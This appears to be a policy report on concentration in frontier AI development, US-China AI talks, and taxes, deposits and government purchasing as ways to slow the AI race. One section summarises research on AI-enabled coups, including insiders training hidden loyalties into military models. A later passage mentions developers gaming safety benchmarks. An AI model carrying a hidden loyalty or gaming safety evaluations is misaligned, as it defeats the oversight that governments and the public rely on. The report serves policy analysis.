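The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which nearly match, although the American one calls AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

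The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access six days later, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the result, telling CNBC afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was vaguer, reporting that Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that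 understanding to other weapons.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is. In the payoff example, these measures might raise trust or bring the two estimates of p closer. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

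### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't pay for a frontier developer, so they must get advanced AI from someone else. Buying access to American models is the easiest way, but the supplier can withdraw it. In 2026, the US government told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

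Open-weight models are safer in this respect, because nobody can recall a copy that a country already has. But many of the best are Chinese, and American policymakers have discussed restricting them. Users also need chips to run them, and getting those chips may require an American licence.

Some countries host data centres in return for better access to chips. This has worked well for the United Arab Emirates, since BIS presumes that it will approve most licences for chips going there. It has worked less well for Malaysia, which now needs licences for advanced chips. The November rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of about 45 countries with this requirement, because BIS suspects that some of their imports end up in China.

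In those five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. According to Epoch AI, five American companies already held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This exemption is likely to increase their share.

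A richer country can support a developer that stays some distance behind the leaders, as France has done with Mistral and the Emirates have done with the Institute of Foundation Models. In the earlier cost illustration, staying a year behind cost about 6 per cent as much as leading. Several countries could also share the cost of a joint project. The money would buy them a model they could keep using if the United States cut them off, but they would still need foreign chips to train its successor.

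The Netherlands has a different kind of influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has so far used its control over exports mainly to support American restrictions on China. Threatening to withhold machines from American suppliers would give it strong leverage to bargain for access to frontier models, but it would also risk American retaliation.

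## What harm could concentration do even if the systems are safe?

Even if every AI system reliably did what its owner intended, a few powerful owners could still do harm. They might charge too much, refuse service, bend the law in their own favour or even take over the government. A country that buys its AI from abroad can also lose access to it. Better safety research wouldn't prevent these harms. The evidence for the milder ones is much better than the evidence for a takeover.

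### Prices and profits

An economic rent is income beyond what a supplier needs to stay in business. Suppose 100 million people value an AI assistant at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $100 a month, and each user costs $10 a month to serve. A monopolist makes the most money by charging $55 a month. It has 45 million subscribers and earns about $2 billion a month above its running costs, while another 45 million people go without the assistant even though they value it at more than the $10 it would cost to serve them.

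Some of that $2 billion has to pay for training. If training costs $1 billion a month, only the remaining $1 billion or so is rent, and a price of about $23 would cover all costs and attract 77 million subscribers. A large margin over the cost of serving customers therefore doesn't prove that a developer earns rents. Anthropic's margin over that cost was 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, yet it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Prices for AI of a given quality have also fallen quickly. Economic models predict large rents at frontier developers, but nobody has clearly observed them yet. Nvidia is more likely to earn such rents because it has far less competition.

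Rents would matter much more if AI replaced workers. Suppose a company can replace an employee who costs $100,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 a year to run. If several developers compete for the company's business, the price will be close to $20,000, and the company and its customers will share the $80,000 saving. A single developer could charge almost $100,000 and keep nearly all of the saving, and the employee loses the job in either case.

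In *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr compared two similar futures. In one, competition makes AI cheap and helps small businesses thrive, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports. In the other, a handful of companies win the market, and income shifts from workers to those companies' owners. Barr was not making a prediction and spoke only for himself, according to Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026). He also said that vigorous competition has so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that less advanced models could meet many of a small business's needs, according to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*.

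Barr cited labour's share of US national income, which was 52.8 per cent between April and June 2026, the lowest on record. It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until 2001. AI developers can't have caused most of that fall, because it began two decades before ChatGPT, part of it reflects measurement problems, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was only about 0.2 per cent of US GDP.

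The gains from a further shift would go mostly to people who are already rich. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own about a third of the country's wealth, and the bottom half own 2 per cent. If households shared AI profits in proportion to their wealth, the bottom half would get 2 cents of every dollar.

Barr had already made the argument about concentration in July, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), where he said the advantage of AI leaders might prove unprecedented. He took his reasons largely from Korinek and Vipra, so his speeches aren't independent evidence that the market will concentrate. He said competition alone would not reduce inequality, since labour and capital markets help determine who gains.

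The same shift could happen between countries. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, argue, also on theoretical grounds, that winner-takes-all dynamics favour countries at the technological forefront. For example, an Indian call centre that replaced its staff with an American model would send abroad money that it used to pay in local wages.

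### Suppliers that can refuse service

Concentration leaves users dependent on a few suppliers, which can cut off their access. Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone after the US government demanded a licence for foreign users, and OpenAI announced plans to cut off the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

A customer with several possible suppliers can switch, but switching costs money. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $2 million to rebuild its software around another developer's model. Its current supplier can raise the price by almost $2 million over the life of the contract before the hospital has a reason to leave. If no comparable model exists, the supplier can charge up to the full value of the service. Economists call this hold-up. Developers have shown that they can cut customers off, but large-scale hold-up is still a theoretical prediction.

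Outside researchers also depend on developers, because they need permission to study a closed model and can't repeat an experiment once the developer has withdrawn the model. A developer could use this power to stop critics from studying its models. Researchers can study open-weight models freely, but the best of them trail the frontier by months.

Smaller AI firms rely on larger ones for money as well as chips. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* reports that Barr, speaking in Milan on 16 November, said cloud companies and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. He said the investments were a small share of the investors' balance sheets but critical to the recipients. A start-up may therefore hesitate to complain to a competition authority about its main supplier, though this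 is conjecture. Asianet Newsable also reports a warning from Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, that when a few companies have so much influence, people can mistake their success for infallibility.

Governments may come to depend on the largest companies' survival. The Federal Reserve estimates that the seven largest AI firms could owe more than $3 trillion under leases, guarantees and other commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, though that is the maximum. If one of those firms got into trouble, a government might feel obliged to rescue it. Barr is less concerned about direct losses, because debt has financed only a limited part of the boom so far.

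### Lobbying and expertise

A government that might have to rescue a company has a reason to regulate it gently, and a concentrated industry can lobby more easily. Suppose a rule would cost developers $900 million, split equally. If there are three developers, each loses $300 million and would gladly spend $10 million to stop the rule. If there are three hundred, each loses $3 million and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson made this general argument in 1965.

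AI companies and their investors clearly lobby, as shown by the campaign against SB 1047 in California and OpenAI's comments on the White House strategy. It is much harder to show that lobbying changed the result. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he might have done so without the lobbying. It is also unclear how much concentration adds to the industry's influence, because an industry with many firms can lobby through a trade association, and the largest AI companies often disagree with one another.

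Voters also limit how much political influence money can buy. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid AI buildout helped swing the November 2026 midterm elections.

Expertise may give developers more lasting influence than money does. If only three companies know how to test a frontier model, officials will have to ask those companies which tests are practical. Even honest answers would probably favour rules that the three already find easy to follow. This conjecture is plausible but would be hard to test without a comparable industry that had more developers.

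### Taking power without accomplices

Voters and officials can restrain powerful people only while the powerful need their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove that need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and they can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers that reliably obeyed their owner would have stormed it. Making AI obedient, which helps to prevent accidents, therefore makes this danger worse.

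Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that the people most likely to use it for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company where an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its next-generation model. Without proper oversight, they begin to use it to gain power for themselves. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk, but this group could have the model do most of the work. The group might also train a hidden loyalty into models the company sold to the armed forces.

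*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an automated army could change hands without a battle, because a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of its weapons as well as disabling its owner. The paper also argues that a small lead could become permanent if growth keeps accelerating. If output doubled every year, a group six months ahead would always produce about 1.4 times as much as its rival. But if the doublings took 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, the same lead would give the group nearly five times its rival's output by the end of its fourth doubling.

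The danger of an AI-assisted coup is conjectural. No small group has used AI to seize a state, and no existing AI can replace an army or a civil service. The argument about growth rests on a mathematical model, and shortages of chips or electricity could end the predicted acceleration early. Having more developers wouldn't necessarily make a coup harder, because a president who could force every developer to cooperate would face little more resistance from five than from one.

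### The case for few developers

AI could also free terrorists from their need for accomplices. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes groups that share no ideology but could each supply something the other lacks, such as technical skill or access to a target. AI could find these matches and synchronise the attacks. The paper describes more severe attacks as a realistic possibility, but notes that the strongest ties in such networks are personal and that AI may not be able to replace them. Like the coup scenario, this is conjecture about capabilities that AI might soon provide.

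Every extra frontier developer adds another place where a thief could steal a dangerous model, an employee could leak it or a manager could publish it. Spreading control widely enough to stop a would-be dictator could therefore give a terrorist the same capabilities.

Governments could also inspect a few developers more thoroughly than many. With sixty qualified inspectors, a government could place twenty at each of three developers, but only two at each of thirty. Inspectors could help prevent coups by checking who uses unreleased models and for what purpose. However, the three developers would probably have more political influence, and the inspectors would have fewer companies to compare.

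High profits could pay for safety research. In the example of the AI assistant, the monopolist has about $1 billion a month left after paying for training, while a developer that charges $23 has nothing left. The money could matter, since a large increase in safety effort made catastrophe much less likely in Gan's model. But the monopolist's shareholders might prefer dividends, and the company could neglect safety without losing customers to rivals.

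### When is another developer worth the risk?

Leaving accidents aside, another developer is worth having if it reduces the expected harm from concentration by more than it increases the expected harm from misuse. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a probability a of trying to seize power, and each rival has an independent probability b of stopping them. With N developers, the chance of a successful seizure is roughly

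Na(1 − b)ᴺ⁻¹

An extra developer might stop a seizure of power, but its own leaders might also attempt one. Going from N developers to N + 1 reduces the danger only if b, the share of attempts the new developer can stop, is above 1/(N + 1). A second developer therefore has to be able to stop more than 50% of attempts, while a fifth has to be able to stop more than 20%.

In the table, a is 1 per cent, b is 60 per cent, and both kinds of catastrophe count as equally bad. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

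| Developers | Chance of a seizure | Total risk if each developer adds 0.2% from misuse | Total risk if each adds 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.20% | 1.30% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 1.20% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 1.08% | 1.38% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 1.06% | 1.46% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 1.13% | 1.63% |

If each developer adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe, four developers are safest, but at 0.3 per cent a single developer is. A small disagreement about misuse can lead to opposite policies. If a misuse catastrophe were only half as bad as a seizure of power, the safest number would be five at 0.2 per cent and four at 0.3 per cent. If each rival had only a 30 per cent chance of stopping a seizure, five developers would be more dangerous than one even without misuse. Lower prices and less dependence also favour having several developers, but they would determine the best number only if both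 catastrophes were very unlikely.

The misuse risk a new developer adds depends largely on how it releases its models. Selling supervised access is much less risky than publishing a model that anyone can modify. The risk also depends on how fast other developers catch up. If open-weight models match the frontier after five to nine months, having fewer frontier developers delays misuse by only that long. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix vulnerabilities in software before attackers had the same tools.

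The chance of a seizure of power depends on how soon AI can replace soldiers and officials, and on whether rival developers are really independent. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, so the leaders of one developer might be able to disable another before it could intervene. Governments could judge how soon AI can replace soldiers and officials much better if they checked who has access to unreleased models and who can command automated weapons. They could also judge developers' independence much better if they found out which companies can switch off a rival's computers.

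## Would taxing AI slow the race or spread its gains?

A government could tax AI to discourage racing or to share the winner's income. These aims conflict because a tax high enough to end the race would leave no winner's income to share.

### A tax on the winner

Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the team that builds AGI. In their contest, a team invests up to its competition coefficient, a/c − b, where a is the ceiling on its chance of success, c is its unit cost and b is the difficulty of the research. If the government takes a share t of the prize, the team's costs stay the same but winning is worth less. Its coefficient becomes

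(1 − t)a/c − b

The table applies this to the stronger team in the earlier example, with a ceiling of 0.5, a unit cost of 0.05 and a difficulty of 2. The last column is the government's expected revenue if AGI is worth $1 trillion to the winner.

| Tax on the winner | Investment | Chance of success | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 40% | $0 |
| 20% | 6 | 37.5% | $75 billion |
| 50% | 3 | 30% | $150 billion |
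| 60% | 2 | 25% | $150 billion |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

Tax revenue peaks at a rate of about 55 per cent. A 50 per cent tax cuts investment by more than 60 per cent but lowers the chance of achieving AGI by only a quarter, because the last units invested add the least to that chance. A moderate tax therefore reduces spending a lot without making AGI much less likely.

A uniform tax can also change who leads. Suppose a rival has the same unit cost, a ceiling of 0.35 and a difficulty of 0.5, so it has less potential but does well on a small budget. Without a tax, its coefficient is 6.5 and the first team keeps it out. The two teams' coefficients are equal at a tax of 50 per cent, and at 60 per cent the rival leads by 2.3 to 2. The rival gives up only at about 93 per cent. The tax favours teams that can manage with little money, including those that do so by skimping on safety.

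The tax reduces investment only because teams still bear their full costs. If the government also refunded half of every team's costs, a 50 per cent tax would halve both gains and costs, and the stronger team would still invest 8. This tax would raise nothing on average, because competition leads the team to spend its whole expected gain on racing, which leaves no profit for the government to share.

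Gan's model of the takeoff period suggests that a tax would slow the race only if it fell on the prize for leading. With three developers, waiting a month is worthwhile only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. A proportional tax on everything developers earn does not change this threshold, because it shrinks the prize and their other income equally. By Gan's formula, a tax that took half of the prize and nothing else would lower the threshold to 5.75 points. Developers would slow down, but by much less than under a common rule, where the threshold is 0.25 points.

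### A lower rate for friendlier systems

Naudé and Dimitri want the tax to fall as AGI becomes friendlier to human interests. If the government gives each system a friendliness score, f, between 0 and 1, the simplest tax rate is 1 − f. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6 would save the winner of a $1 trillion prize $100 billion in tax. A team with a 30 per cent chance of winning should be willing to spend up to $30 billion on the improvement.

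*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a similar tax, equal to a system's revenue multiplied by its misalignment, meaning how far it departs from what humanity wants. A system with revenue of $100 billion and a misalignment of 0.01 would pay $1 billion. But revenue is a poor measure of the harm a system could do, and the tax would be the same whether the 0.01 represented rude answers or a small chance of catastrophe.

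Either tax needs a trustworthy score. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warns that firms might pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk. With $100 billion at stake over a tenth of a point, developers would have an enormous incentive to game the score in this way.

Timing is a harder problem. A score given before release can't cover everything the system will do later. Waiting makes the score more accurate, but the tax is least reliable against the most dangerous systems, because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe and a winner powerful enough to defy the government could refuse to pay. If the government can collect an 80 per cent tax only half the time, the effective rate is 40 per cent, and the stronger team invests 4 instead of nothing.

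### Paying for danger in advance

A deposit avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the prize, but if its system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. A developer comparing going first with coming second ignores that loss because it would suffer the same loss either way.

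Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Going first beats coming second once a safe AGI is worth more than 12.5, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. But the leader expects a net gain only above 37.5, because it also faces an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe. The two developers together expect a net gain only above 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, the range Tan calls the suicide region, a developer deploys even though it expects a net loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region.

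This result assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too, so the shared danger does restrain them.

In Tan's equations, a developer puts down a deposit before deployment and loses it if the system proves unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 200, twice the harm to one developer, would make the leader wait until AGI was worth 62.5. Nobody could put down twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, so the rule is more useful for disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits still help, since a deposit of 50 doubles the value AGI must reach before the leader deploys it, from 12.5 to 25.

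Tan's text describes a different rule, under which a developer forfeits the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. A deposit of 40 would then be enough in the example, because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it. This rule is easier to enforce, but it deters only uncertified releases, so safety would depend on how good the certifiers were. A developer that expected total dominance might also choose to give up the deposit.

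### Would dearer compute make AI safer?

A tax on compute takes effect earlier, during research and training. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster. A higher price makes them buy less for both purposes. When developers are identical, this makes a disaster less likely only if

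θ > α/β

Here α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster halves its compute but keeps the same split between safety and performance. If θ is 2, its chance rises to 85 per cent, because a less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, its chance falls to 77 per cent, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a less capable system.

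Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for frontier models. They cite a 2022 study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, but that is weak evidence about catastrophic risks. A compute tax would probably slow development, but it is much less clear that it would make the resulting systems safer.

A government could instead subsidize compute for one developer. If the subsidy were large enough, the developer's rivals could no longer compete, and it could concentrate on safety. But this would also leave frontier development almost entirely to that developer, with the dangers of concentrated power. A smaller subsidy can intensify the race and make a disaster more likely.

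Even helping the more careful developer can backfire, because a reckless rival may cut more corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only when the careful developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. They checked these results by computing many cases rather than by mathematical proof.

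### Profits, revenue, compute or tokens?

A tax meant to share AI's gains doesn't need to be higher for more dangerous activities. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax changes behaviour best when it falls close to the harmful activity, while taxes on profits or revenue are better suited to redistribution. The table shows estimates of what several taxes would have cost Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and made an operating loss. The estimates assume that Anthropic would not have changed its behaviour and that all its revenue came from selling tokens.

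| Tax | Cost to Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any tax on operating profit | Nothing | Developers can spend their profits on racing |
| Tax on profits above a normal return | Nothing | Exceptional profits may be a reward for risk |
| 3 per cent of revenue | $0.5 billion | Developers owe it even when they lose money |
| 10 per cent surcharge on token sales | $1.7 billion | It misses training and research |
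| 10 per cent of compute spending | About $1 billion | It also makes useful services dearer |

About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026 went on training, research and its employees' own use, so a tax on tokens sold to customers would leave most of the compute used for racing untaxed. Such a tax could also encourage large customers to run models themselves. A tax on compute purchases would cover training, but developers could avoid it by building their own data centres unless it applied to those too.

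A fixed charge per token has further problems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises objections from Dave Friedman. Developers write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Friedman also says that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. The OECD's quality-adjusted estimate is much lower, with prices roughly halving each year. Even at that rate, a charge of $1 per million tokens would rise from 10 per cent of a $10 price to 80 per cent of a $1.25 price in three years.

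### Flat charges favour the largest firms

A fixed charge per task also raises costs proportionally more for cheap models. In July 2026, a DeepSeek model cost about 3 cents per task, while some more capable models cost up to $3. A 3-cent charge would double the cost of using the DeepSeek model and add 1 per cent to the cost of using a $3 model.

A flat licence fee would reduce the number of developers. Under the textbook formula used earlier, N = √(S/F), a market with $400 billion of spending (S) and an entry cost of $4 billion (F) has room for ten firms. A fee of $2.25 billion per firm would leave room for eight and raise $18 billion. A 4.5 per cent tax on revenue would raise the same amount and leave room for nine.

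Exempting small developers from the tax would help, although Faivre and Cen warn that firms may restructure to stay below the threshold. They also expect large AI companies to lobby for exemptions and for rules that shift the cost to smaller ones. But small firms already have accountants and file tax returns, so a tax may burden them less than a new safety regime that requires specialist staff.

### The American proposals

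Several American politicians and executives proposed AI taxes in 2026. The businessman Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow included a token tax in a plan to support workers. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo preferred a 10 per cent surcharge on token sales, reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei raised the possibility of a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of models.

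Other proposals would tax electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose office commented on Faivre and Cen's paper, called for a tax on data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

A modest electricity tax would hardly slow the race. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would pay about $88 million. Over five years, the tax would add about 1 per cent to the $38 billion cost of building and operating the site. That is unlikely to make a developer cancel the project, but the revenue could help residents whose electricity bills have risen.

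Small taxes could still pay for oversight. In fiscal year 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. A 0.1 per cent levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million. A tax is also politically easier than a common rule on development, because Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other laws often need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

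### If AI replaces workers

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) is about how governments could raise money if AI did most of the work. It doesn't analyse taxes designed to slow or steer AI development. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper's web page discloses, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of the country's output, is

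L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the most that labour taxes can raise is about 42 per cent of output at the current American labour share of 52.8 per cent, and less than 10 per cent if that share drops to 10 per cent. American governments collect about 25 per cent of GDP in taxes. Labour taxes alone could not raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29 per cent.

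Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Such a tax applies to spending from both wages and wealth, and it does not discourage saving if the rate stays constant. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5 per cent could replace all current American taxes. Token taxes would fit this system if they applied only to final consumers, since taxing the tokens businesses use would discourage production.

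They would save compute taxes for a later stage, when AGI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on AGI capital is about 4 per cent a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. Until then, they object to compute taxes because these discourage investment, but a government trying to slow the race would want that effect.

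Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing economic rents at every stage, because an investment that was worthwhile before the tax remains worthwhile after it. But that holds only if the government treats losses and gains alike, which is difficult in practice. The government also has to distinguish rents from rewards for risk. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion, and one earns $50 billion while the others earn nothing. The winner's $40 billion profit looks like a rent, but the five together have only broken even. Taxing the winner without refunding the losers would discourage all five from investing.

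### Promises and public shares

Developers could adopt a windfall clause, which is a promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to share exceptional profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. Tan models it as an agreement that gives the loser part of the prize, so developers have less to fear from coming second.

In the deployment example, promising the loser 40 per cent of the prize makes the leader wait until AGI is worth 62.5, just as a deposit of 200 does. If the money went to the public instead, the winner would have to give away 80 per cent for the same delay, because the loser would still get nothing. A windfall clause that benefits the public therefore slows the race less per dollar than one that benefits a rival.

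Both versions depend on the winner keeping its promise, which is weak protection for the public if the winner can revise it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, an arrangement that resembled a windfall clause, but in 2024 it committed to replacing that structure, before there was any AGI windfall to share.

A public wealth fund would own shares, so it would not rely on a promise about future profits. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one through a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. A 5 per cent stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. If the developer's value rose tenfold, that would become about $1,500 per American. Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance because they pay the most if AI makes its owners very rich.

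If the government took a stake in a developer without paying for it, the prize for winning the race would shrink slightly. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, a 5 per cent stake lowers the stronger team's investment from 8 to 7.5. If the government bought new shares instead, it would give the developer more money to race with. Either way, the government would profit from the developer's success, which could make it more reluctant to regulate.

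### Countries that import AI

Countries without a frontier developer have little AI stock to tax. Wossnig simulates an economy in which AI gradually takes over more work and compares a country that owns the AI, such as the United States, with one that pays a foreign owner for it, such as Britain.

In the owning country, the main problem is inequality among residents. A wealth tax reduces the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one household has everything. An income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves it near 0.63. Wealth is distributed far less equally in every real country than a coefficient of 0.15 implies, so the comparison between the taxes is more credible than the exact number.

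Most of the lasting gain from AI in Britain goes abroad as licence fees. Suppose a British company pays £30 million for an AI service that costs its American supplier £10 million to provide. The company deducts the fee as a business expense, so Britain's tax on company profits doesn't apply to it, and the remaining £20 million, which is economic rent, goes abroad. Wossnig finds that taxes on robots, compute and tokens also largely fail to capture this money. Britain can capture some of it by taxing AI revenue earned in the country or by withholding part of each licence payment. A 10 per cent levy on the £30 million fee would raise £3 million, although a supplier without close competitors might raise its price to compensate.

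Competition could be worth more to Britain than the levy. If another developer offered the same service for £15 million, the British company would save £15 million. But the British government can introduce a levy by itself, whereas it can't easily create another frontier developer.

If the simulation holds the AI rent at about an eighth of output, foreigners end up owning about 70 per cent of the capital stock. If the rent instead grows with automation, it reaches roughly a quarter of output, and foreign ownership approaches 100 per cent. These results depend heavily on Wossnig's assumptions about how owners save and how large the rent becomes, so they are not forecasts.

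### Tax competition

A levy on sales in Britain is hard to avoid because it depends on where the customers are. Developers can more easily move new data centres, intellectual property or reported profits to a country with lower taxes, as Faivre and Cen point out. Taxing only domestic developers would also make foreign models more attractive. Taxing every developer's sales to domestic customers avoids both problems, but does little to slow a developer that sells mainly to other countries.

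Taxing the winner is especially risky for one country acting alone. Suppose the stronger team is American and the weaker one, with a coefficient of 6, is in a country without the tax. Once the American rate exceeds 20 per cent, the foreign team takes over and invests 6. Total investment falls only from 8 to 6, however high the American tax goes. If both countries charged 50 per cent, the American team would stay ahead and investment would fall to 3.

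Naudé and Dimitri recognised that taxing AI would eventually require global coordination, but they thought this was not urgent because only a handful of countries did advanced research. An agreement would need few parties, since all the developers at or near the frontier are American or Chinese. But each government would want to be sure that the other was collecting the tax and not returning the money to its developers as subsidies.

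## Could governments steer development by what they buy?

A government can also influence developers as a customer before anyone has built AGI. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) recommended combining a tax with public procurement of innovation, the government purchase of products that do not yet exist. The government would buy advanced systems that fell short of AGI but met public requirements. For example, it might require a system to have limited autonomy, to help workers instead of replacing them, or to be proven in a simulated world before it acted in the real one. Such a contract would be an intermediate prize, which a developer could earn without winning the race to AGI.

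### How a purchase changes the race

In the contest described earlier, a team invests up to a/c − b, where a is the ceiling on its chance of building AGI, c is its unit cost and b is the difficulty of the research. Suppose the government offers a prize worth α for an intermediate result, on a scale where AGI is worth 1, and d is the ceiling on the team's chance of achieving only that result. The team now invests up to

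(a + αd)/c − b

The stronger team in the earlier example has a ceiling of 0.5, a unit cost of 0.05 and a difficulty of 2, so it invests 8. If α is 0.2 and d is 0.5, it invests 0.6/0.05 − 2 = 10. Its chance of building AGI rises from 40 per cent to about 42 per cent.

If AGI were worth $1 trillion to the winner, the government would offer $200 billion for the intermediate result and expect to pay about $83 billion. The team would spend $500 billion on the race instead of $400 billion. The purchase therefore speeds up the race, whereas the tax slows it down.

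Naudé and Dimitri recognised that an intermediate prize would make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. In 2018 they also claimed that it would raise the quality of research, but the summary of the version they published in 2020 omits this claim. Their equations don't measure quality, so any improvement would have to come from the requirements in the contract.

The effect on speed also depends on who can get the contract. Suppose the government bought from every developer that met a safety standard, and this doubled the value that developers keep regardless of who wins the race. In Gan's model with three developers, a month's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 5.75 percentage points instead of 8.25. A tax that took half the prize would lower the threshold by the same amount. But developers that care more about winning than about profit might spend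 the extra income on racing.

### Combining the purchase with a tax

A tax and a purchase that apply equally to every system can cancel out. The tax lowers the value of winning by ta, where t is the tax rate, and the purchase adds αd. With the numbers above, a 20 per cent tax exactly offsets the purchase, and the team invests 8 again. The government expects to collect $80 billion from a winner and to pay $80 billion for an intermediate result, so it would break even on average without changing the speed of the race.

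Combining a tax with government purchases can favour safer systems if the tax falls on unsafe ones and the government buys only safe ones. The table adds a careful team with a ceiling of 0.4 and the same costs and difficulty as the less careful team. For each team, it shows the most that the two teams can invest in total before that team would make a loss. Only the team with the higher limit invests.

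| Policy | Less careful team's limit | Careful team's limit | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | Less careful team |
| Purchase open to both | 10 | 8 | Less careful team |
| Purchase from the careful team only | 8 | 8 | Either or both |
| 10% tax on the less careful team only | 7 | 6 | Less careful team |
| That tax, and purchase from the careful team only | 7 | 8 | Careful team |

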